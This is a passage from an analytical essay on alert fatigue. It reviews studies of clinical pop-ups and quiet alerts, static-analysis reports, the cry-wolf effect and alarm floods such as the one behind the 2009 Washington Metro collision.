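Unlike the staff at Knight, doctors have a clear duty to read the alerts they receive about their patients. Hardeep Singh and colleagues, who found the faulty alert setting in Houston through their work on cancer screening, also measured what happened to other abnormal results in the same Veterans Affairs record system.

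*Timely follow-up of abnormal diagnostic imaging test results in an outpatient setting* (2009) tracked alerts about scans and X-rays on which the radiologist had found something that needed attention. *Notification of abnormal lab test results in an electronic medical record* (2010) did the same for four kinds of blood test. Both studies counted an alert as unacknowledged if the doctor had not opened it within two weeks. They then used medical records, and calls to the clinicians where the records were unclear, to check whether anyone had followed up the result within about a month.

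| | Imaging | Blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,196 | 1,163 |
| Unacknowledged | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| No timely follow-up, all alerts | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| No timely follow-up, acknowledged alerts | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No timely follow-up, unacknowledged alerts | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Acknowledgement only weakly predicted timely follow-up. The difference between acknowledged and unacknowledged alerts was not statistically significant in either study, though it was in the same direction in both. When the two sets of alerts are combined, 6.8% of acknowledged alerts and 9.8% of unacknowledged ones lacked timely follow-up, so opening the alert may help a little. But about nine in ten patients whose doctors didn't open the alert still got timely follow-up, presumably through other channels, as in the cancer screening study.

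A hospital that checked only unacknowledged alerts would overlook most of the results that lacked timely follow-up. Across the two studies, there were 171 such results, and doctors had acknowledged the alerts for about 138 of them. The studies cannot show why follow-up was late or missing in each case. Some doctors may have opened a result between appointments and forgotten it once the alert left the inbox.

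Sending an alert to more people did not help. In the imaging study, the system sometimes alerted two clinicians, for instance when someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the scan. Compared with alerts sent to one clinician, the odds were about twice as high that the alert would go unacknowledged and that the patient would get no timely follow-up. Each clinician may have assumed that the other would respond. But cases that involve two clinicians may also be harder to coordinate for other reasons, so the second alert was not necessarily the cause. Knight's emails also went to a group, and nobody in it had the job of answering them.

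When the radiologist also telephoned the clinician, the odds of missed follow-up were roughly an eighth of what they were otherwise. Radiologists presumably called about the most worrying scans, which doctors would have followed up faster anyway, so some of that difference would have existed without the call. But a call, unlike a message to an inbox, lets the radiologist know whether anyone has answered.

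### Overnight lists and comments on new code

Facebook's programmers were also responsible for dealing with the errors that an automated tool found in their code. They ignored almost all of the tool's first reports, but began fixing most of the errors it reported once the company delivered the reports at a different time.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how programmers responded to reports from Infer, a tool that checks code for likely errors without running it. At first, Infer analysed all of Facebook's Android code every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team reviewed the list and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost none of the programmers did anything, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

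The team then set Infer to analyse each change when a programmer submitted it for review by colleagues, and to post its findings as comments on the code. The share of reported problems that programmers fixed rose from near zero to more than 70%, although the analysis and the rate of false reports were the same as before.

Distefano and colleagues give two reasons. A programmer who receives an item from an overnight list has to stop current work and recall code that may be months old, whereas during a review the code is still fresh. The team also didn't know who should fix each problem on the overnight list. During a review, it is obviously the programmer who just wrote the code and is waiting for approval.

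This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, and the first figure rests on a few dozen reports. The two sets of problems also differed. Many on the overnight list were in code already in use, apparently without trouble, so a programmer could reasonably doubt that they were urgent. A problem in a new change is easier to fix, and a colleague reviewing the change can see the comment too. These differences must have produced some of the improvement, but it is hard to believe that they explain the whole rise from almost nothing to 70%, especially since the team had already found a suitable person for each item on the list.

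The result also shows that requiring people to look at alerts has limits. The programmers knew about the reports, most of which were correct, but they still had to interrupt other work to act on them.

### What a log does well

A record that is useless during an emergency can still help investigators afterwards. Besides its alarm printer, Three Mile Island had a recording device called a reactimeter. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed it temporarily during the plant's startup and never removed it. The commission found that it preserved a large amount of information for analysing the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not require plants to have one, so investigators were lucky that it was there.

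Knight's emails did not help the people who received them, but they too were useful afterwards, because the SEC used them to show that the fault was already producing errors 89 minutes before the market opened. Records like these can serve as evidence even if nobody reads them on the day, provided that they are complete and their times are correct. The printer at Three Mile Island jammed and some of its information was permanently lost, so it failed as a record as well as an alert.

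A log can also show a trend that no single reading reveals. At Three Mile Island, water from the stuck valve ran into a drain tank whose instruments were on a panel outside the main operating area. Malone and colleagues noted that no chart recorded the readings. Operators who walked over to the panel saw only the current values and could not tell whether the pressure was rising or falling, which a simple paper trace would have shown.

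Recording too much spoils this advantage. Some paper charts in the same control room showed as many as 72 measurements, which made them difficult or impossible to read.

Other patterns appear only when someone compares records from different days or sites. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Staff at any one plant saw a stuck valve as a repair job, but the nine cases together showed that the valve was unreliable and that operators needed to know how to recognise the failure.

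Some people noticed part of the danger before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators would 18 months later. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote in an internal memorandum that the same events at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another power company raised related concerns. The commission that investigated the accident found that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed these warnings on to the companies running the reactors.

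## Are quiet flags from prediction models acted on as often as pop-ups?

The evidence about printouts, logs and emails comes mostly from accidents, or from changes like Facebook's, which altered when each report arrived and who received it, as well as its form. The suicide-risk trial at Vanderbilt isolates the effect of the alert's form much better, because the clinics, the prediction model and the message stayed the same while software chose at random whether the clinician got a pop-up or a quiet line.

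### The Vanderbilt trial

The model uses diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details that the hospital already holds. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the neurology clinics in the trial had 7,732 appointments with patients with movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, or problems with memory and behaviour. Some of these patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, have an increased risk of suicide, but the clinics did not routinely screen everyone for it.

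The estimated risk reached the 2% threshold at 596 appointments, 8% of the total. Walsh and colleagues used the record software to randomise these appointments, 289 to the pop-up and 307 to the quiet line alone. The 71 clinicians were mostly doctors, with some psychologists, nurse practitioners and genetic counsellors. The same clinician could see both versions because the software randomised appointments, not clinicians. The quiet line also appeared at the pop-up appointments and stayed on screen after the clinician closed the pop-up, so the trial measured the effect of adding a pop-up to a quiet line.

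| | Pop-up | Quiet line | Year before, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician recorded a decision to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians decided to do an assessment at 121 of 289 appointments with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the quiet line (4%), so the share was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. Walsh and colleagues describe the difference as 18-fold, which is a ratio of odds. When planning the study, the team came close to guessing the rate for the quiet line, but clinicians acted on twice as many pop-ups as it had expected.

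### Decisions and documented assessments

That lead shrinks when the measure is documented assessments. Of the 12 clinicians who decided to assess a patient after a quiet line, 11 documented an assessment, compared with 63 of the 121 who decided to after a pop-up. Clinicians who notice a line in a side panel, hover over it and record a decision are already interested in the question, while some who click on a pop-up mainly want it off the screen. Even so, the pop-up produced documented assessments at six times the rate of the quiet line. With only 12 decisions in the quiet group, two more missing notes would have cut its follow-through from 92% to 75%.

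Comments that clinicians typed into the alert may account for some of the 58 missing notes in the pop-up group. Most of the 40 comments in the trial were about whether the clinician had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. But only 27 came from the pop-up group, so these comments can account for fewer than half of the missing notes.

The year before, with no alert at all, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment at 8% of appointments with similarly high-risk patients, twice the rate in the quiet group. A warning about suicide seems unlikely to make clinicians ask about it less, so the difference may come from how assessments were counted. The reviewers read the notes from every appointment in the trial, yet all 11 assessments reported for the quiet group came from the 12 appointments with a recorded decision. None were reported for the other 295, though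 at the earlier rate there would have been about 23.

The published figures may therefore omit assessments by clinicians who never touched the alert. A clinician could have read the quiet line, asked the patient about suicide and written it up without hovering over the line. If so, the true rates were higher in both groups. The trial gives no sign that the quiet line was better than no alert, and only weak evidence that it was worse.

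The study also can't show whether responding helped anyone. The hospital recorded no suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the model's percentages had been right, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. The hospital's records may have missed attempts that other hospitals treated. If they didn't, the model greatly overestimated the risk for these patients, and the clinicians who didn't act on the quiet flag may have missed little.

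### Who notices the quiet version?

A small laboratory study supports the simplest explanation for the 4%, that many clinicians did not see the line. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) asked 12 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York to work on an imaginary patient with heart failure who was not taking a recommended drug. In one version, a pop-up recommended the drug when the clinician started to order blood tests. In the other, the same message was behind a link in a sidebar checklist.

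Seven of the 12 participants did not quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven had just seen the same content in the pop-up version. One participant said of the link, "I never would have noticed it in the first place".

A laboratory study of twelve people cannot establish how often clinicians miss such links on a ward, but the participants' reasons for preferring one version are informative. A second-year resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the quiet alert. A first-year resident, who was busy entering orders, thought the pop-up would be more useful. The quiet version suits people who already have a routine for checking it, as with the error log that a technician opens once a shift.

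Some participants thought neither version was meant for them. Surgical staff and clinicians covering for colleagues did not consider it their job to start a heart drug. They wanted to dismiss the alert for themselves but leave it in place for whoever was responsible, which would be sensible but would count as a rejection in most statistics.

People who open a quiet alert tend to give it some time. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined 616 noninterruptive alerts that primary care doctors had opened. In 34% of cases, the doctor went straight to the patient's record. In the rest, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Doctors went to the record after 55% of alerts that recommended a medication, 47% of those that recommended a test, and 28% of those that only gave information. These figures exclude unopened alerts, so they are weak evidence of how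 often quiet alerts work overall. They fit the Vanderbilt pattern, in which few clinicians responded to the quiet line but nearly all who did followed through.

### Pop-ups that close within three seconds

Clinicians usually spend much less than 15 seconds on a pop-up. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups over 17 months at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of hospital pop-ups and 39% of outpatient ones in under three seconds.

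Many of the Duke alerts were reminders to fill in details such as a patient's weight, which a clinician who has seen the same box many times can recognise at a glance. Safety alerts stayed open longer, for a median of 5.2 seconds. The alerts took little time overall, as the median clinician saw 12 a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. Elias and colleagues suspect that the interruption itself wears people down.

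The Vanderbilt pop-up was unusually rare. It appeared 289 times to 71 clinicians in six months, or about four times each, so few of them had much chance to tire of it. At Duke, doctors in some clinics kept a new alert about high blood pressure open for a median of 10 seconds at first, but only six seconds by the third month. If Vanderbilt used the same kind of pop-up for a dozen other risks, the 42% response rate might not last.

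*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of decline at a hospital campus in Singapore. A pop-up reminded doctors to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter, because leaving one in for a long time can cause an infection. It came back each time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months, doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 13% of the total in less than a second, which is too fast to read the text.

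To measure habit, the team gave each doctor a score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (action − old score)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, the score is 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten in a row. When a doctor's score rose by one standard deviation, the odds of dismissing the next alert rose by 64% to 81%, depending on α. Average response time also fell, from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

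The score cannot distinguish habit from a settled opinion. A doctor who has decided that a patient needs the catheter, and dismisses the reminder ten times because giving a reason takes longer, gets the same score as a doctor who never read it. The dismissals in under a second are better evidence of habit, though some may come from doctors who read the alert the first time it appeared.

The 91% figure also makes doctors appear less responsive than they were. The alerts came from only 1,874 patients, an average of about 35 each. If doctors had dismissed 34 alerts for each patient and dealt with the catheter on the 35th, the dismissal rate would have been 97% even though every patient got a response. Doctors did something other than dismiss the alert 5,813 times, an average of about three times per patient, but many patients could still have had no response.

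### When interruption makes no difference

A randomised trial found no advantage in forcing clinicians to respond to an alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about the dangerous combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause bleeding. One group got a standard passive alert in the ordering software, and the other got a custom alert that they had to answer.

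Clinicians followed 25% of the custom alerts and 28% of the passive ones by not reordering the drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

This passive alert had an advantage over the line in the Vanderbilt side panel because it appeared in the software that clinicians were using to order the drug. If most of them saw it, requiring a response would have added little. The tasks also differed, in that clinicians at Vanderbilt had to consider a question that might never have occurred to them, which a pop-up is good at raising, whereas Strom's clinicians had already chosen a drug and would have had to change their minds.

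Interruption does seem to matter for other reminders. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts about helping patients stop smoking than to noninterruptive ones. Postponing the pop-up took them no less time than completing it, partly because postponed alerts came back.

A hospital can make a pop-up quiet without losing anything if the pop-up has no effect. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes such a change at the University of Iowa. The alert appeared when at least two of a patient's medications had been on hold for more than 48 hours, in case staff had forgotten to restart them. Clinicians clicked on an action in the pop-up 33,632 times in the six months before the change and clicked on the quiet version 305 times in the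 six months after.

Clicks fell by 99%, but patients got their medications back at about the same time. For drugs on hold for more than 48 hours, the median time was 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Staff did not report more safety problems with medications on hold, although such reports depend on someone noticing the problem.

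The Iowa result doesn't contradict the Vanderbilt trial. The Iowa hospital chose this alert because it already seemed to have little effect on care, and the quiet version may have had no effect either. A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. But the result shows that clicks can be a misleading measure of an alert's effect, since tens of thousands of them made no measurable difference to how long patients went without their drugs.

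### Overridden alerts and later action

If clinicians override an alert but later do what it recommends, a hospital that wants to turn its useless pop-ups into quiet alerts would be wrong to start with the ones clinicians override most often.

An earlier alert at Vanderbilt appeared when a patient's kidney function was getting worse and the patient was taking a drug that could harm the kidneys or build up in the body. For *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2011), kidney specialists reviewed a sample of these alerts and the responses to them. According to HealthExec's news summary of the study, *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, clinicians initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts (82%) but changed or stopped 228 of the 487 drugs (47%) within 24 hours.

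The 47% covers all the alerts, including the 87 that clinicians did not override. Even if all 87 led to a change within a day, the other 141 changes must have followed overrides. So clinicians changed the drug within a day of at least 35% of the alerts they overrode.

Many of the overrides were postponements. The pop-up let clinicians put off the decision until their next session in the ordering software. *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (McCoy, 2010), a dissertation on the same sample, reports 328 alerts that clinicians initially deferred. Several members of a team often saw and deferred the same alert over hours or days. In the hospital's wider data, clinicians deferred an alert a median of four times before anyone gave a definite answer, and they deferred one alert 56 times. The specialists judged only 17% of the responses inappropriate, despite an override rate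 of 82%. They also thought that a fifth of the alerts should not have appeared.

Not all of the later changes can be credited to the alert either, because doctors monitor failing kidneys anyway. *A computerized provider order entry intervention for medication safety* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2010) compared prescribing before and after the alert was introduced. The share of relevant drugs that clinicians changed or stopped within a day rose from 35% to 53%. If nothing else affected prescribing, about two-thirds of the changes made after the alert was introduced would have happened without it.

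The same project included quiet warnings, which appeared in the ordering software and on the printed reports that doctors took on ward rounds. These warnings produced no significant change for drugs that only needed a review and so had no pop-up. According to the dissertation, the warnings appeared a median of 24 times for each affected drug, but clinicians clicked for details less than 1% of the time. The hospital had reserved pop-ups for the more dangerous drugs, which doctors had better reason to change, so the two groups differed in more than how the warnings were displayed.

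*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* covered 5,060 hospital patients with kidney injury. Doctors stopped a potentially harmful drug within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group, so the alerts added about 5 percentage points. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance.

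Another trial found a larger effect from an alert that doctors mostly rejected. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a pop-up that showed primary care doctors a pre-ticked order for a suitable drug when their patients had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6%, and when they accepted a suggested order, they usually left it unsigned.

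In the comparison group, the software ran the alert silently, without showing it to doctors. Patients received treatment in line with the recommendation more often when their doctors could see the alert (49.9% against 34.6%), and their blood pressure fell more. Many doctors evidently took the advice but ordered the treatment in their own way. The alert appeared as soon as they opened the record, often before they had spoken to the patient. The most common reasons for overriding it were plans to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the record or discuss treatment with the patient.

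The ticked orders also caused some errors, which would have counted as successes in a tally of signed orders. In four cases, patients told their doctor about a drug on their list that appeared to have been ordered by accident. One patient had found losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken.

### The TREWS sepsis system

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) may be an exception to the low response rates for prediction models. It uses machine learning to look for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients' records. Researchers studied it at five US hospitals, and Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of its alerts, more than half of them within an hour. The researchers said users of most systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts.

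TREWS would be a strong counterexample to the Vanderbilt result if its alerts were quiet, but it is unclear whether they were. The alerts were part of the electronic record, and clinicians entered their evaluations on a dedicated TREWS page, which either a pop-up or an icon could lead to. The 90% is therefore evidence that staff will answer alerts from a prediction model, but not that they will answer quiet ones.

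The figure also measures an easier step than the Vanderbilt figure does. A clinician could evaluate a TREWS alert by recording that the patient did not have sepsis, and clinicians confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At Vanderbilt, a neurologist who responded to the suicide alert by deciding that no assessment was necessary did not count as having acted. Sepsis is also an emergency that hospital staff expect to treat, while suicide risk is outside a neurologist's usual work.

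Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when no one did. Freethink notes that the researchers describe this as an association, not proof that prompt confirmation saved lives. Teams that take longer may be understaffed or overwhelmed, and their patients may do worse for that reason.

Differences between wards could produce a gap of this size even if the alert did nothing. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis are on a well-staffed ward, where 10% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. Another 100 are on an overstretched ward, where 16% die and staff confirm 30% of alerts promptly. If confirmation has no effect on survival, the death rate is 11.6% among patients with prompt confirmation and 14.7% among the rest. The first rate is about a fifth lower only because more of those patients were on the well-staffed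 ward.

The TREWS comparison included only patients who had triggered an alert, and compared them by how quickly staff responded. The researchers adjusted for as many other differences as they could, including how ill the patients were, so the result is more persuasive than a raw comparison. But it is hard to adjust for everything that makes a team slow on a particular night. The blood pressure trial, by contrast, randomly assigned which doctors saw the alert.

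## Do frequent false alerts explain why people ignore quiet ones?

Hospital staff answered most TREWS alerts but confirmed only a minority of them, while Facebook's programmers ignored an overnight list of mostly correct reports. So whether people respond can't depend only on the share of alerts that are true. But false alerts are a popular explanation for ignored warnings. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when, after enough false alerts, people respond slowly to the next one or not at all, even if it is true.

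### When is a flag worth checking?

Suppose a company runs an error detector over 1,000 customer records, 10 of which are faulty. The detector catches nine of the faulty records but also flags 10% of the 990 sound ones, which adds 99 false flags. Of the 108 flags the reviewer gets, nine are true, so the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are true) is 1 in 12. The detector classifies 90% of records correctly, yet most of its flags are false because sound records far outnumber faulty ones.

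The same detector would look much better in a company with messier data. If 50 of the 1,000 records were faulty, it would catch 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about a third of its flags would be true.

Whether a flag is worth checking also depends on what a check costs and what a true catch is worth. The reviewer should check when

chance that the flag is true × benefit of a true catch > cost of checking

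If a check takes 5 minutes and catching a fault saves 60 minutes of later repairs, checking flags breaks even when 1 in 12 is a real fault. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the reviewer would spend nine hours checking flags to save nine hours of repairs, so small changes in that rate determine whether the detector is useful.

| Sound records flagged | Share of flags that are true | Time spent checking | Repair time saved | Net result |
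|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.4% | 4.9 hours | 9 hours | 4.1 hours gained |
| 10% | 8.3% | 9 hours | 9 hours | Break-even |
| 15% | 5.7% | 13.1 hours | 9 hours | 4.1 hours lost |

The rule assumes that the person who checks a flag also gets the benefit. Suppose a true catch saves the reviewer only 10 minutes and saves another 50 for a colleague who would otherwise have to make the repairs. Checking now saves the reviewer time only if more than half of the flags are true. She would sensibly ignore flags that are true 15.4% of the time, and the company would miss out on the four hours it could have gained.

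The gap is wider when the harm is an injury to a patient or a loss to a customer, because the reviewer may bear none of it. Ignoring the flags can then be a rational use of the reviewer's time but a bad decision for everyone else. If each missed fault harmed a customer as much as losing 600 minutes would, the flags would be worth checking even if only 1 in 120 were true.

### Do people respond as often as alerts are true?

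Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none, which is closer to the rule that people should check every flag of a given kind or none of them.

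Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. When 25% of alarms are true, a student who answers a random 25% makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), while a student who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If missing a real problem is much worse than a wasted response, answering every alarm is best. Whichever error is worse, answering all alarms or answering none does at least as well as answering a random quarter.

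People seem to match probabilities by intuition rather than because they think it is the best strategy. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), participants chose between options with money at stake, and many who matched rated the all-or-nothing strategy as superior once someone described it to them.

Bliss's experiment used audible alarms, but Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used silent ones in four experiments with 256 people in total. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When a detector judged a container of product to be faulty, a red light and a short message appeared, and participants had five seconds to respond while also working out orders for chemicals. In every condition, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The team varied only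 how common faulty containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered only 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all. Individuals used different strategies, although the averages looked like probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

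The second experiment let participants open a picture that showed whether the container was really faulty. Each check took about eight seconds away from the ordering task. With this option, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. They arguably checked too much, since they completed fewer orders than similar groups in the first experiment.

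Making the check nearly twice as long had little effect. But when participants had a third task to do, they ignored most of the alarms that were true only 10% of the time, though they still checked most of those that were true 30% of the time. This fits the rule, because losing eight seconds matters more to someone who is already behind.

False alerts therefore seem to cause neglect mainly when people can't check them or are too busy to. Many reviewers of quiet alerts are busy, so this may well apply to them. But participants in the experiments had a container to judge about every ten seconds and knew where the red light would appear, so the experiments tested whether people believed alerts much more than whether they noticed them. Hardly any of the clinicians at Vanderbilt opened the quiet alert, even though they only had to hover over it.

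### Compliance and reliance

A detector can also fail to alert people to a real problem. Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University therefore separated two kinds of trust. Compliance is acting when an alert appears, and reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong when none does. In theory, false alerts should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range, a fault, in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others heard a spoken alert from one of three aids. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alerts. The third gave no false alerts but missed 32 faults.

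Students with the false-alert aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. They still responded to 93% of true alerts, so false alerts mostly slowed them down, probably because they looked at the gauge before answering. The third aid's misses didn't reduce compliance. When it gave an alert, students answered as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

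Surprisingly, false alerts also reduced reliance. Students with the false-alert aid did worse at the joystick task even while the aid was silent, when they had no reason to watch the gauge because the aid never missed a fault. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already seen signs of this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study of pilots flying simulated drones. Frequent false alerts led the pilots to look more at the instruments the alerts were about and less at their other tasks.

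Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with only visual cues. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in 280 blurred images, and a red or green cue came before 200 of them. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time used the green cues, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time gave them no weight. Varying the accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students treated the red ones.

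Manzey and colleagues saw no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the task. Where it occurs, a detector with many false flags would make reviewers doubt that unflagged cases are free of faults. They might then find faults the detector missed, but they would also lose much of the time it was supposed to save.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Students in a laboratory risk only a few points or euros, while an air traffic controller who ignores a true alert could contribute to a collision. A conflict alert appears on the controller's display when radar data suggest that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five US facilities to check whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how quickly.

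Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones no less often and no more slowly than controllers at other facilities, which is evidence that they had not learned to distrust the alerts. Their aircraft did not come too close together more often either. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

Other research on air traffic control seems to suggest that frequent false alerts do lead controllers to ignore alerts, but its estimates of nuisance alerts can't show this. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft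 was too low. They based those estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a lack of response may have helped to classify an alert as a nuisance in the first place. Better evidence is how controllers treated true alerts, which Wickens and colleagues measured.

The controllers' behaviour conflicts less with the laboratory results than it first appears to. A little over half of the alerts were true, and Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people still responded quickly when only 39% were. Controllers could also check an alert by looking at the two aircraft on the radar display, which is probably quicker than the eight-second check that nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. Many controllers also did not need the alert because they were already watching the traffic.

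Frequent false alerts may still affect professionals. The comparison covered only five facilities, which may have differed in ways that hid an effect. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, warns that controllers might start to ignore such alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

### The Washington Metro collision

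On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the equipment for detecting trains on that stretch of track had been failing for five days. Its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains why alarms in the control centre did not help.

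The Metro's track consists of short sections, each with its own electrical circuit. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. When a train enters a section, its wheels divert the signal, and the control system treats the section as occupied. On 16 and 17 June, technicians replaced part of one circuit and raised the transmitter's power. A stray signal inside the equipment then began to imitate the real one, so that section appeared empty even with a train on it.

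A train that the system could not detect received no speed command, which the onboard equipment treated as an order to stop. Earlier trains had enough momentum to reach the next section, but on 22 June a slower train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system treated the track as clear and sent the following train a command to travel at 55 miles per hour. Its driver pulled the emergency brake, but she could not see the stopped train in time to avoid hitting it. The NTSB thought she had probably come to trust the automatic system (reliance, in Meyer's terms), which had presumably stopped and restarted her train for traffic many times before.

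The control centre's software had an alarm for circuits that appeared vacant when a train should have been there. It went off about 3,000 times a week. Another alarm, for circuits that appeared occupied with no train present, went off about 5,000 times a week. Together, they went off once every 76 seconds on average. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits produced most of these alarms. Because there were so many, the Metro had classified both alarms as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it.

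The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know about the danger, and that so many alarms would have left them "thoroughly desensitized". That is a reasonable inference, but the investigators based it on the number of alarms, not on a measurement of how controllers responded. The display also went back to normal on its own, and the NTSB could not tell what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, so even a controller who believed every alarm would have had no clear instruction to follow.

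Many of the alarms correctly reported circuits that were flickering between vacant and occupied, just as a hospital monitor correctly reports a loose electrode, but they were presumably seldom a reason to stop a train. The software also created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week from flickering circuits and removed them from the display without an alarm if they stayed undetected for 30 seconds. That rule saved controllers from some clutter, but it could not distinguish a ghost from a real train that had stopped on a dead circuit.

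The pattern of alarms was more informative than any one of the 8,000, because a circuit that fails to detect almost every train for five days is plainly broken. The Metro's engineers have a program that searches stored data for such failures, and after the accident they began reviewing its results twice a day. Grouping the alarms by circuit would have produced a short list of circuits, most of which warranted sending a repair crew.

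### Alarms that state their own likelihood

The Metro's software ranked alarms by type, so a dangerous failure had the same "minor" label as a harmless flicker. A likelihood alarm instead shows how likely each alert is to be true, for example with red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested three versions of an alarm system in a simulated chemical plant with 44 students, who could not check the alerts. The versions differed only in how they labelled the alerts. Each gave 68 alerts for 100 containers and used an equally accurate detector.

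| Version | Alert | Share true | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two types | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three types | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
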